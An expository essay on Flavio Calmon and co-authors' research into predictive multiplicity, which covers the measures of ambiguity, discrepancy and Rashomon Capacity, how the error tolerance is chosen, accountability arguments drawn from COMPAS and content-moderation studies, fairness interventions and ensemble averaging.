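# Flavio Calmon on predictive multiplicity and the accountability of deployed AI

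## What predictive multiplicity is and how it is measured

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models for one task perform about equally well on average but give conflicting predictions for the same case. For example, a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay, and the model it deploys rejects one applicant. The bank could have developed a second model, equally accurate across all applicants, that would have approved her. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, so her rejection may depend on something like the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting weights or the order of the data. In this context, a decision is arbitrary when it depends on a development choice for which nobody has given a relevant reason.

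Flavio Calmon, an information theorist at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, has worked on this problem with co-authors since 2019. Information theory is the mathematics of how much a signal can reveal about its source, and one of his measures of multiplicity comes directly from it. Much of his work on multiplicity concerns how it affects people subject to automated decisions.

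### From Breiman's Rashomon effect to conflicting predictions

Breiman (2001) had already described the underlying observation in his essay *Statistical Modeling*, calling it the "Rashomon Effect" after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. His main illustration was a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically fit the data within 1% of the best. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on test data, which is held back from training. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, he got 32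 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman was mostly concerned with explanation. If equally good equations rest on different variables, an analyst cannot tell from any one of them which variables matter. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, traces his term through later research on variable importance and robust algorithms to a recent surge of interest in machine learning. An early paper in that surge was *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, which Charles Marx, Calmon and Berk Ustun posted in September 2019 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They focused on predictions rather than explanations, partly so that affected people could contest the choice of model.

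Models that explain an outcome differently can still make the same predictions. Suppose a lender's records list each applicant's income twice, as a monthly and as an annual figure. One model could put all its weight on the monthly figure and another all its weight on the annual one, yet both would give every applicant the same score, so the choice between them would not affect anyone's loan. But two models that give one person different predictions must use her data differently. A large collection of good equations, such as Breiman's, therefore doesn't establish whether the choice among them changes anyone's decision. To find out, someone has to compare their predictions case by case.

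### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun start from a baseline model $h_0$, usually the most accurate one that a developer can find within some class of models $H$, such as all linear classifiers. Write $L(h)$ for the error rate of a model $h$. The error tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than the baseline a model may perform and still count as a competing model. The Rashomon set collects all the competing models in the class:

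$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\,h \in H : L(h) \le L(h_0) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Two measures of conflict follow, for a dataset of $n$ people with records $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competing model:

$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{h \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one competing model:

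$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{h \in R(\varepsilon)}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they match. The formulas contain the same parts in a different order. Computing ambiguity means searching the whole set separately for each person, so a different model may flip each prediction. All the flips counted in discrepancy must come from a single model.

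An example from the 2019 paper separates the two. Four hundred points fall into four equal cells according to two yes-or-no features, with the positive cases in two opposite corners. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, and no such rule can get all four cells right. The best it can manage is three, and there are four ways to do that:

| Feature 1, feature 2 | True label | A | B | C | D |
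|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | − | **+** | − | − | − |
| no, yes | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| yes, no | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| yes, yes | − | − | − | − | **+** |

Each classifier errs on one cell (in bold), so all four have an error rate of 25%. Any two of them differ on two cells, so the discrepancy is 50%. With A as the baseline, at least one of the other three disagrees with it on each cell, so ambiguity is 100%. Because the four classifiers have the same error rate, this happens even at a tolerance of zero, and every prediction depends on which classifier the developer happened to pick.

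Accuracy limits discrepancy. In a yes-or-no task, when two models disagree on a case, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of disputed cases therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, a limit that the four classifiers reach (25% plus 25%). Accuracy does not limit ambiguity in this way. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes a task with 1,000 cases and a class of models that includes, for each case, a model that is wrong only on that case. If one mistake in 1,000 is allowed, every case is ambiguous, although each of these models differs from a perfect baseline on only one case. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when the models are nearly identical. It shows that some competing model would change each affected person's prediction, but that model may be rare.

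Pairwise disagreement, which takes rarity into account, is the chance that two competing models drawn at random decide a case differently. If a share $p$ of the competing models predict "yes", the chance is $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half when the models split evenly. In the four-cell example, three of the four classifiers agree on any given cell, so pairwise disagreement is 0.375 for every cell. Its drawback is that it depends on how one draws the models, whereas ambiguity and discrepancy depend only on which models are in the set.

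Marx, Calmon and Ustun computed ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear classifiers by using integer programming, which finds the best solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To test whether a person's prediction is ambiguous, the program finds the lowest error rate that a linear classifier can reach while flipping that prediction. If that rate is within the tolerance, the prediction is ambiguous.

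They applied the method to recidivism prediction, including the data that the news organisation ProPublica published on defendants scored with COMPAS, a tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. On that dataset, switching to a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could change over 17% of the predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model (the ambiguity). Many predictions can change while accuracy barely moves because the two models make mistakes on different people. If they conflict on 17 people out of 100, the better model is correct for nine of them and the other for eight, so their overall accuracy differs by only one percentage point. The researchers trained these classifiers themselves, so the figures describe the prediction problem and not the commercial tool.

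### Scores, thresholds and Rashomon Capacity

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold, often 0.5, turns into a decision. Hsu and Calmon point out that this step can exaggerate the conflict between models. If one model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.49 and another gives her 0.51, one approves her loan and the other rejects it. The outcome matters to her, but the models hardly differ, since both scores place her case close to a coin toss.

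Their experiments suggest that this is common. They trained 100 neural networks per dataset, varying only the random starting weights, and kept those whose loss was within 0.05 of the best. Loss is a penalty that grows as a model puts more probability on the wrong answer. On the COMPAS data, 38% of cases could get conflicting predictions from the remaining networks. The share was 50% on a dataset of American high-school students, where the task was to predict who would score in the top half of a mathematics test. Hsu and Calmon attribute these high figures to the networks giving similar scores to both classes for most cases. On both tasks the networks were right less than two thirds of the time on average, so one would expect many cases to fall near the threshold.

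They wanted a measure that applies to the scores themselves, one person at a time. It should equal 1 when all competing models give that person the same score, and it should equal the number of classes, $c$, only when each class has some competing model that assigns it to that person with certainty. Adding models to the set should never lower the measure.

Their solution, Rashomon Capacity, uses the theory of communication channels and can be explained with a guessing game. One player secretly picks a competing model, using odds that both players know. She then draws a label for the applicant, "repays" or "defaults", with the probabilities that the chosen model assigns, and shows the other player only the label. If all the models give the applicant the same score, he learns nothing about which model she picked. If there are two models, and one assigns a 100% chance of repayment while the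 other assigns 0%, the label identifies the model. With even odds, he then learns one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Channel capacity is the most he can learn on average, in bits, when she sets the odds to make the label as revealing as possible. Raising two to that power converts bits into something like a count of distinct predictions, so zero bits becomes 1 and one bit becomes 2.

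In symbols, let $p_j$ be the list of class probabilities that model $j$ gives this person and $w_j$ the odds of picking that model. Then

$$\text{Rashomon Capacity} = 2^{C}, \qquad C = \max_{w}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_j w_j\, D(p_j \,\|\, q)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The inner minimum finds a centre $q$ for the scores, which turns out to be their weighted average, and the sum measures how widely the scores spread around it. With two classes and fixed odds, the spread reduces to the entropy of the average score minus the average of the separate entropies. Entropy here is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It measures the uncertainty in a score $p$, from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at $p=0.5$.

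Hsu and Calmon compare two sets of scores for one person: 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 from three models, and 0.85 and 0.10 from two. They state only that the second set has the larger capacity despite having fewer models, but the values can be calculated from the formula. In the first set, the middle score doesn't add to the capacity, which is highest with weights close to one half each on 0.45 and 0.60. The average score is then 0.525, with an entropy of 0.998 bits, while the entropies of the two separate scores average 0.982 bits. The difference is 0.016 bits, and raising 2 to that power gives a capacity of about 1.01. In the second set, the average score is 0.475, again with an entropy of 0.998 bits, but the separate entropies average only 0.539 bits because each score is closer to 0 or 1. The difference is 0.459 bits, which gives a capacity of about 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 2.

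Hsu and Calmon warn that capacity can look small even when scores differ a good deal. Scores of 0.29 and 0.71, for example, give a capacity of only about 1.1. For their COMPAS case study, they trained 1,000 networks with different random seeds. Among networks with nearly the same loss, the scores for a 49-year-old with two prior offences ran from 0.27 to 0.89. That is a capacity of about 1.24, and the decision would depend on the network at any ordinary threshold. A 45-year-old with 20 priors had scores from 0.03 to 0.35, a capacity of about 1.1. This second case shows that thresholds can hide conflict as well as inflate it. Every score is below one half, so ambiguity counts no conflict at the usual threshold, but a court that saw the raw score would see a very different level of risk depending on the seed.

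Capacity can also be computed for decisions by treating each one as a score of 0 or 1. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of almost exactly 1, but the resulting decisions, 0 and 1, have a capacity of 2. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both capacities, for instance in the model cards that document a model for its users. That seems right, since the decision is what affects a rejected applicant, while the scores help show why the models conflict.

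### Why searches usually find too little conflict

A Rashomon set may contain infinitely many models, and for neural networks nobody can list them all. But Hsu and Calmon prove that for each person, at most $c$ of the models, where $c$ is the number of classes, give the same Rashomon Capacity as the entire set. With two classes, these are the models that give the person the highest and lowest scores. Any score in between is a mixture of those two and does not increase the capacity.

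The search for a given person therefore only has to find the models that give her the most extreme scores. Hsu and Calmon start from a trained network and adjust its weights to raise her score for one class, stopping when the average loss passes the permitted ceiling. They then do the same for the other class. In their experiments, this method found higher capacities than retraining with 100 different seeds. This makes sense because networks retrained at random aren't particularly likely to give her conflicting scores.

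Both methods still give underestimates, because each measure of the worst case (ambiguity, discrepancy or capacity) is a maximum over the whole set, and a search reaches only part of it. Hsu and Calmon also stopped nudging once a score passed 0.9, which limited what they could find. The integer programs of Marx, Calmon and Ustun avoid the problem of incomplete search, but only for linear classifiers. A broader class of models with the same limit on error could increase the conflict but not reduce it.

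### Choosing the error tolerance

Every figure so far depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Raising it admits more models, so the worst-case measures can only stay the same or increase. If the tolerance is too large, the set includes models that really are worse, and disagreement with a worse model doesn't show that the deployed one is arbitrary. If the tolerance is zero, the set may contain only the baseline, even though the baseline may have beaten the runner-up only because of which cases were in the test data.

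The usual remedy is to tie the tolerance to statistical uncertainty. Hsu and Calmon suggest computing a confidence interval for the lowest loss, for example by recomputing the loss on many random resamples of the test data, and counting a model as competing if its loss is below the interval's upper end. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test cases, so quadrupling the cases roughly halves the tolerance.

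*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses a version for error rates, citing *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023), which Calmon co-wrote. The method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, around the baseline's error rate. It then finds the higher error rate whose own interval begins where the baseline's ends. The tolerance is the difference between the two error rates, and it depends only on the baseline's error rate, the number of cases and the confidence level. For a baseline that errs on 10% of 1,000 test cases, the tolerance at 95% confidence is about four percentage points. With 10,000 cases, it is a little over one.

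*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* acknowledges that checking whether intervals overlap is not a formal test of equality. The rule can class two models as indistinguishable when a more sensitive test would distinguish them, which enlarges the Rashomon set. The paper therefore also applies McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two models conflict to check whether one is right significantly more often. For example, if two models conflict on 17% of cases, as in the COMPAS result, and one is right in nine of every 17 conflicts and the other in eight, it would take about 6,500 new cases to tell them apart at the 95% level. A tolerance of one percentage point is therefore reasonable for a dataset of a few thousand people but loose for a lender with millions of records.

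The same dependence makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Marx, Calmon and Ustun found 44% ambiguity on the COMPAS data, using an exact search over linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best error rate. Hsu and Calmon found 38% for neural networks, but they used a sample of 100 and set the threshold by loss (within 0.05 of the best) instead of error rate. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that neural networks suffer less from the problem.

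More data reduces some multiplicity but not all. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) identifies limited data as one source, and the multiplicity it causes shrinks as samples grow. The conflict in the four-cell example would remain with any amount of data, because the four linear classifiers would still tie at 25% error. A richer class of models that could combine the two features and get all four cells right would end the conflict.

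## Why an arbitrary choice of model weakens accountability

A decision can depend on the choice of model without wronging anyone, but Calmon and his co-authors argue that this dependence undermines accountability. They make the case most fully in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues, 2024), which defines an accountable model as one that people can understand, challenge, scrutinise and revise. They add that explaining a model is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

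The argument is spread over several papers. Its steps are:

1. Competing models give some people conflicting predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun showed this for recidivism prediction.
2. The developer deploys one of these models without a reason that bears on those people. Gomez and colleagues observe that outsiders don't know how companies choose between equally good models, and they call a choice made without a clear reason a lottery.
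3. Those people's outcomes therefore have no such reason behind them. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, make this point about models trained with random noise to protect privacy. If retraining could easily flip a decision, they argue, it depends on the randomness and not on relevant features of the case.
4. Nobody can discover this by inspecting the deployed model alone. Gomez and colleagues point out that the conflict appears only when someone compares the predictions of several models.
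5. The affected person therefore cannot know that the choice of model is something to contest. Gomez and colleagues conclude that people cannot identify or appeal this kind of arbitrariness by probing the deployed model.

The bank's model bases its rejection on facts about the applicant, such as her income. The outcome lacks a reason in the sense that the bank has no reason to use those facts in a way that rejects her when an equally accurate model uses them in a way that approves her.

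Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who sometimes flips a coin to decide whether a post should come down. The judge follows no rule, flips the coin more often in cases about some groups than others, and hides which rulings came from the coin. In their view, this violates procedural justice even when the coin gives the legally correct result.

### The content-moderation study

Gomez and colleagues imitated a company building a moderation tool. At the start of 2024 they tested the eight English-language toxicity detectors with more than 3,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The most accurate was ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) on ToxiGen, a dataset in which most toxic statements contain no slurs or swearing.

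The researchers repeated the fine-tuning 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 models whose training error was close enough to the original's under the Clopper–Pearson rule. To check that the results did not depend on one model, they repeated the process with the runner-up, a smaller model fine-tuned on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They kept 16 of those 20 runs.

Across four test datasets, ambiguity was 34.2% for the ToxiGen family and 23.9% for the Jigsaw family. Pairwise disagreement was 8.3% for ToxiGen and 6.9% for Jigsaw. The table shows ambiguity by dataset, along with the accuracy of the original model that each family imitates.

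| Test dataset | ToxiGen original: accuracy | ToxiGen family: ambiguity | Jigsaw original: accuracy | Jigsaw family: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28.6% | 66.9% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 34.1% | 56.9% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 34.4% | 62.4% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 31.9% | 65.9% | 26.6% |

Ambiguity also varied with the group a text targeted. In the ToxiGen family, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and around 30% for texts attacking women or men. The gap was wider in the Jigsaw family, where racist texts had more than twice the ambiguity of texts attacking women or men. The labels record whom a text targets, not who wrote it, so these results are better evidence of whether a group gets consistent protection from abuse than of whether moderation silences its members. Gomez and colleagues raise both concerns.

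The researchers used two further datasets with labels from multiple annotators to test whether the models conflict only where people do. The models conflicted more often on texts that divided the annotators, but they also conflicted on texts where the annotators were unanimous. Some of this unanimity is weak evidence, because one dataset includes texts with only one annotator. The other, a collection of Wikipedia comments, has at least eight annotators per text.

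Gomez and colleagues then interpret the results through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Article 19 allows restrictions on expression only if they are provided by law and necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting the rights of others. Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, and Articles 2 and 26 forbid discrimination. They conclude that deploying these models would violate all three protections. In their view, the violations of expression and fair procedure come from the randomness, not the size of the figure, and there would be no such violations if clear and explainable differences between the models accounted for the 34%. For discrimination, they hold that unequal rates of arbitrariness are a violation even if someone can explain them.

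The covenant binds states, not companies, but Gomez and colleagues argue that platforms answer to its principles indirectly, through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. Their standard for discrimination is also very strict. Any moderator, human or machine, will find some subjects harder than others, so probably no system could show exactly equal rates of conflict across all of them.

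### How far the coin comparison holds

Gomez and colleagues write that the judge flips a coin in 34% of cases, but their own figures show that the models split much less evenly than that on average. Pairwise disagreement averages 8.3% over all texts. Since it is zero wherever the models agree, it averages about 24% over the contested 34%, whereas a fair coin would give about 50%. Disagreement of 24% corresponds to a split of roughly 86 to 14, or 30 models against five.

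That average could combine some even splits with many texts on which only one model's answer differs from the rest. But at most about 40% of the contested texts, or 14% of all texts, could be near-even splits. On most of the contested texts, a large majority of the models give the same answer.

The 34% also depends on how many models the researchers trained. Ambiguity never falls as models are added, so another hundred runs would probably have raised it. This may also explain part of the gap between the two families, since one has 35 models and the other 16. Pairwise disagreement doesn't inherently rise as models are added. It is also closer to a user's concern, because it estimates the chance that a decision would have changed if the company had trained its model with a different seed. For the ToxiGen family that chance is about one in 12, which would still affect a great many posts on a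 large platform.

The original ToxiGen model was also often wrong, with an accuracy of only 58% to 68% on three of the four datasets. Its 58% on DynaHate, which was built to fool classifiers, was barely better than a moderator would have done by approving everything, since about 56% of those texts are not toxic. The 35 models qualified as competing by their error on ToxiGen's training texts, which does not guarantee that they perform equally well on other data. For a company using such a model on such texts, errors would be a more immediate problem than arbitrariness. But the conflict persists where the model is more accurate. On ToxiGen's own test texts, accuracy was 83.4%, ambiguity was 28.6% and pairwise disagreement was 6.8%.

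The comparison also suggests a fresh toss for every case, whereas a trained classifier gives the same text the same answer every time. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this difference with several equally qualified job applicants. Choosing among them at random treats them alike because each has the same chance, while choosing the first in alphabetical order does not. Randomness in training produces one fixed classifier that then decides every case, so they regard it as no better than the alphabetical rule, since a person disfavored by either will lose each time she applies.

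### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman reject the idea that people have a general right to non-arbitrary decisions. They ask what a rejected borrower could mean by calling a lender's algorithm arbitrary. They think she most plausibly means that it serves the lender's own aims badly, since an algorithm is a set of rules and she can't mean that it follows none. But then she is claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue his profits efficiently, and they see no basis for such a duty.

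They allow for exceptions. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the announcement. In criminal justice, the interests at stake create a duty of accuracy. They argue that the wrong in these cases lies in the broken promise or the neglected duty, not in the arbitrariness itself.

Their definition creates a problem for the accountability argument. Under it, a borrower must point to another method that would serve the lender better to show that the lender acts arbitrarily. But a competing model is only about as good as the deployed one, so by this definition a lender who picks one of several equally accurate models at random has not acted arbitrarily.

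Content moderation and criminal justice may both fall under the exceptions, which makes the disagreement narrower than it looks. A platform that publishes rules about what users may post invites them to rely on those rules. Ordinary lending and hiring remain in dispute. There, a defender of the accountability argument can reply that the borrower is objecting to the lack of a reason, not to inefficiency. The lender could have approved her without any loss of overall accuracy, and he can give her no reason for refusing. Creel and Hellman consider a similar complaint about lotteries and answer that a lender may have a good reason to hold one, such as a belief that it is the fairest way to allocate loans. But a developer who never looked for competing models did not choose a lottery for its fairness. Measurements of ambiguity cannot settle whether the lender owes the borrower a reason, because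 that is a moral question.

Creel and Hellman also give reasons to think the applicant may still have something to contest. They write that she can use an explanation to discover that a forbidden factor such as race was used, learn what to improve, or correct a false record, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. Each of these requires an explanation of only the deployed model. The argument from multiplicity therefore shows only that she cannot contest the choice of that model over its competitors.

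Creel and Hellman's concern is arbitrariness at scale. They cite a report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates. If such a system rejects someone because of an accidental pattern in its training data, she loses access to a large part of the job market, not just one employer. They think exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion cannot provide. Breaking up monopolies might not be enough, because different companies' algorithms can make the same mistakes when they learn from the same data.

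On this view, variation between decision-makers can help applicants. Suppose a borrower applies to ten lenders, and 30% of the competing models would approve her. If all ten lenders use the same randomly chosen model, there is a 70% chance that they all reject her. If each lender independently picks its own model at random, the chance that at least one approves her is about 97%. She needs only one approval, so the second arrangement is better for her even though the expected number of approvals is three in both cases.

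Kulynych and colleagues reply that this reasoning does not carry over to health care, where a patient wants the correct diagnosis rather than one favourable answer out of ten. If diagnostic models conflict, one of them may delay treatment she needs or recommend treatment when she is healthy. They add that information about multiplicity is useful in either setting, because people can use it to judge how likely another decision-maker is to reach a different result. The two positions are compatible, since variation helps a person who can try several decision-makers and needs only one to say yes, but not a patient with a single diagnosis or a defendant before a single court.

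### Choices that follow convention

Developers might object that few of their choices resemble a coin toss. *Systemizing Multiplicity* distinguishes three kinds of choice that could support this objection, although the paper does not use them that way and itself adopts the example of the coin-flipping judge. A choice is intentional if the developer understands its effects and makes it to achieve a particular result. It is conventional if the developer makes it without knowing its effects, out of habit or convenience or because it is the only option available. It is arbitrary if nobody can predict its effects before training, as with a random seed. Most real choices mix these elements.

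In the content-moderation study, Gomez and colleagues searched for the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, left many other settings at the software's defaults, and drew the seeds from a random-number service. A company that did the same could say that it had reasons for most of its decisions, and that well-tested defaults are a sensible way to save time and money.

Those reasons matter to the company, but they aren't relevant to the person whose post it removes. The fact that a setting is the default doesn't explain why her post counts as toxic when an equally accurate model would have left it up. The accountability argument therefore covers conventional choices as well as random ones, as long as it requires a reason relevant to the affected person rather than just any reason.

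Conventions may even do more harm than random choices. If every developer follows the same conventions, their models will tend to reject the same people, which is the exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman. *Systemizing Multiplicity* recommends arbitrary choices over conventional ones when this exclusion is the greater danger and an intentional choice is impossible. That advice may be unpopular. The review cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues in which people strongly disliked any randomness in automated decisions.

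### Human decision-makers as a buffer

In many settings a model only advises a person, who might ignore its quirks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on past decisions to predict admission, one using the previous year's applicants and the other using the previous two years'. The models ranked admitted applicants above rejected ones about equally well on later applications held out from training. Each gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications.

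For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced it. If the score swayed them, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

They found little sign of this. Among the 14,305 applicants with differing scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21), which could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

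The result offers limited reassurance. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted 5.44% of applicants, so a one-point effect would be nearly a fifth of the admission rate. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight in general or discounted only small differences. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences.

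The experiment nonetheless shows that conflicting predictions need not lead to noticeably different decisions. When experts have real discretion and plenty of other information, someone would have to measure how the predictions affect their decisions before calling those decisions arbitrary. When software removes posts without human review, conflicting predictions lead directly to different decisions.

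In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), Calmon and another group of co-authors argue that human discretion can itself escape scrutiny in the training of language models. Developers often pay annotators to choose the better of two responses, then train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. The researchers compare these annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a deployed model can repeat the annotators' judgements across millions of conversations at once. They call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus of principles, rather than when it depends on a random seed. Using 21 principles from an earlier project, they found that when there was a consensus, human annotators went against it 28.9% of the time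 in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic and 14.4% of the time in one from Peking University. These rates are only a rough guide to the annotators' conduct, because the datasets came without a full list of the principles behind them and a language model, GPT-4o, judged which response each of the 21 principles favoured.

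## Why accuracy, fairness and privacy checks miss arbitrary decisions

Before deploying a model, a developer may check its accuracy, compare its performance across groups such as men and women, and protect the privacy of the people whose records it was trained on. A model can pass all of these checks even though another model that also passes them would reverse many of its decisions. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), Calmon and his co-authors argue that developers should therefore assess arbitrariness as well as accuracy and group fairness. They also found that some methods for making models fairer make the models disagree with each other more.

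### Equal accuracy for every group

Group fairness means that a model performs about equally well for each group on some chosen measure. In the simplest version, overall accuracy equality, that measure is accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and two models that each make ten mistakes per group. Both models are 90% accurate for both groups, so both pass. If they make their mistakes on the same 20 people, they agree about everyone. If they make them on entirely different people, they disagree about 40 of the 200 applicants. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends on the number of mistakes, regardless of which applicants they affect.

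With more models, the conflict can spread to everyone. Long and colleagues show that $m$ models with error rate $r$ can all satisfy accuracy equality perfectly and still have an ambiguity of

$$\min\{100\%,\; m \times r\}$$

Ten models with a 5% error rate can make half of all predictions ambiguous, and 20 can make all of them ambiguous. With 20 models, each is wrong about a different 5% of every group, so only one model gives a different prediction from the rest for each person.

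The proof does not limit the model class. It assumes that for any set of people, some model is wrong about exactly those people. Linear classifiers, for example, usually cannot meet this assumption. Long, Hsu and colleagues make a weaker claim in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, the published version of the paper. They show that for any number of models above $1/r$, there is some dataset on which ambiguity reaches 100%. They extend this result to statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. For accuracy equality, they also require that the group sizes share a common divisor large enough for the errors to divide evenly, and that people with identical records have the same true label. The theorem therefore establishes that good accuracy and fairness scores cannot rule out severe conflict, but experiments are needed to measure how much conflict occurs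 in practice.

### How a fairness constraint can create a tie

A fairness requirement can increase conflict between models' decisions even though it rules out some models, as an example from Long and colleagues shows. The example uses mean equalized odds, which averages the gap between groups in approval rates for qualified applicants and the same gap for unqualified applicants. If a model approves 80% of qualified applicants in one group and 70% in the other, and 25% and 15% of unqualified applicants, the measure is 0.10.

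In the example, each person has a single feature $x$, and the model gives a "yes" to everyone above some cut-off. A cut-off of zero gives a lower error than any other. But its fairness gap is 0.15, and the developer has to keep the gap to 0.1 or less, which rules out zero and the cut-offs close to it. The two best remaining cut-offs, one on each side of the excluded range, have indistinguishable accuracy and fairness. A person whose $x$ lies between them gets a "yes" from one model and a "no" from the other. The constraint has raised the number of best models from one to two, even though it permits fewer models.

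A developer could still have a good reason to prefer one of the two. The lower cut-off approves more people, so it produces more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals, and a lender or a hospital may care much more about one of these errors than the other. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) illustrate a similar case in *When mitigating bias is unfair*. One model closes a gap between men and women by rejecting a man whom the original model accepted, and another closes it by accepting a woman whom the original rejected. The two models have the same accuracy and fairness scores, but checking their acceptance rates would show that the first accepts a third of applicants and the second two thirds.

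### What fairness interventions did to real predictions

Long and colleagues tested several fairness interventions, which change a model or its outputs to reduce gaps between groups. In one test, they used data on 14,509 American high-school students to predict whether a student's ninth-grade marks were above the median. They trained ten random forests, which average many decision trees, and changed only the random seed. They then applied an intervention to each forest to reduce the gap between white and non-white students. The ten models mostly agreed before the intervention. Afterwards, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but for about 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip.

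The second dataset was a sample of 50,000 candidates for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The interventions cut the fairness gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. The researchers also computed the standard deviation of each candidate's score across the ten models. Two of the interventions reduced this spread in the lower half of the distribution but raised it sharply in the upper half. For the worst-affected candidates it reached about 0.5, meaning roughly half the models gave them a score near 0 and the others a score near 1.

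A third intervention, called "leveraging", did not cause this problem, and its models agreed on 90% of the candidates. Strict and loose fairness constraints also led to about the same spread when they used the same method. Both results suggest that the extra conflict comes from how a method achieves fairness rather than how much fairness it achieves. Even with leveraging, however, some people still had the maximum spread when the underlying models were random forests.

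The interventions push scores towards 0 and 1, which can exaggerate small differences just as a threshold does. Long and colleagues checked for this in the published version by comparing the interventions with the original models' yes-or-no decisions instead of their scores, and concluded that it explains some of the increase but not all of it. Setting aside students with very little spread both before and after the intervention, the largest group was students on whom the original models had all agreed. Their median spread after the intervention was about 0.15, a real but modest increase. If one model in ten had reversed its decision outright, the spread would have been 0.32.

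Krco and colleagues provide independent evidence from five datasets. They took one model per dataset, applied several interventions that reached similar accuracy and fairness, and recorded whose outcome each one changed. Of the people whose outcome was changed by at least one intervention, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. This measure is demanding because adding an intervention can lower the share but never raise it. They also ran each intervention ten times. On American census data, one intervention changed about 19% of outcomes in a typical run, but only 0.06% of outcomes changed in every run. Another, which adjusts decisions near the threshold, changed the same 11% every time because it has no random element. Long and colleagues found a large spread with an intervention of this type, but they applied it to ten different starting models.

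Fairness scores can depend on chance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, cites Ganesh and colleagues, who found substantial variation in group fairness between training runs. When a developer reports a good score from one run, it may therefore be due to a lucky choice of random seed.

### Averaging several models

Long and colleagues propose an ensemble, which averages the scores of several competing models. Its score depends less on any one seed. They prove that if two developers each average $m$ independently trained models with equal weights, the chance that their scores for a given person differ by $\nu$ or more is at most

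$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}$$

The bound on the probability that two ensembles disagree starts high but falls exponentially as $m$, the number of models in each, grows. For the two to agree within 0.1 on one person with 95% certainty, the bound requires about 877 models in each ensemble. For 1,000 people at once, it requires about 2,260.

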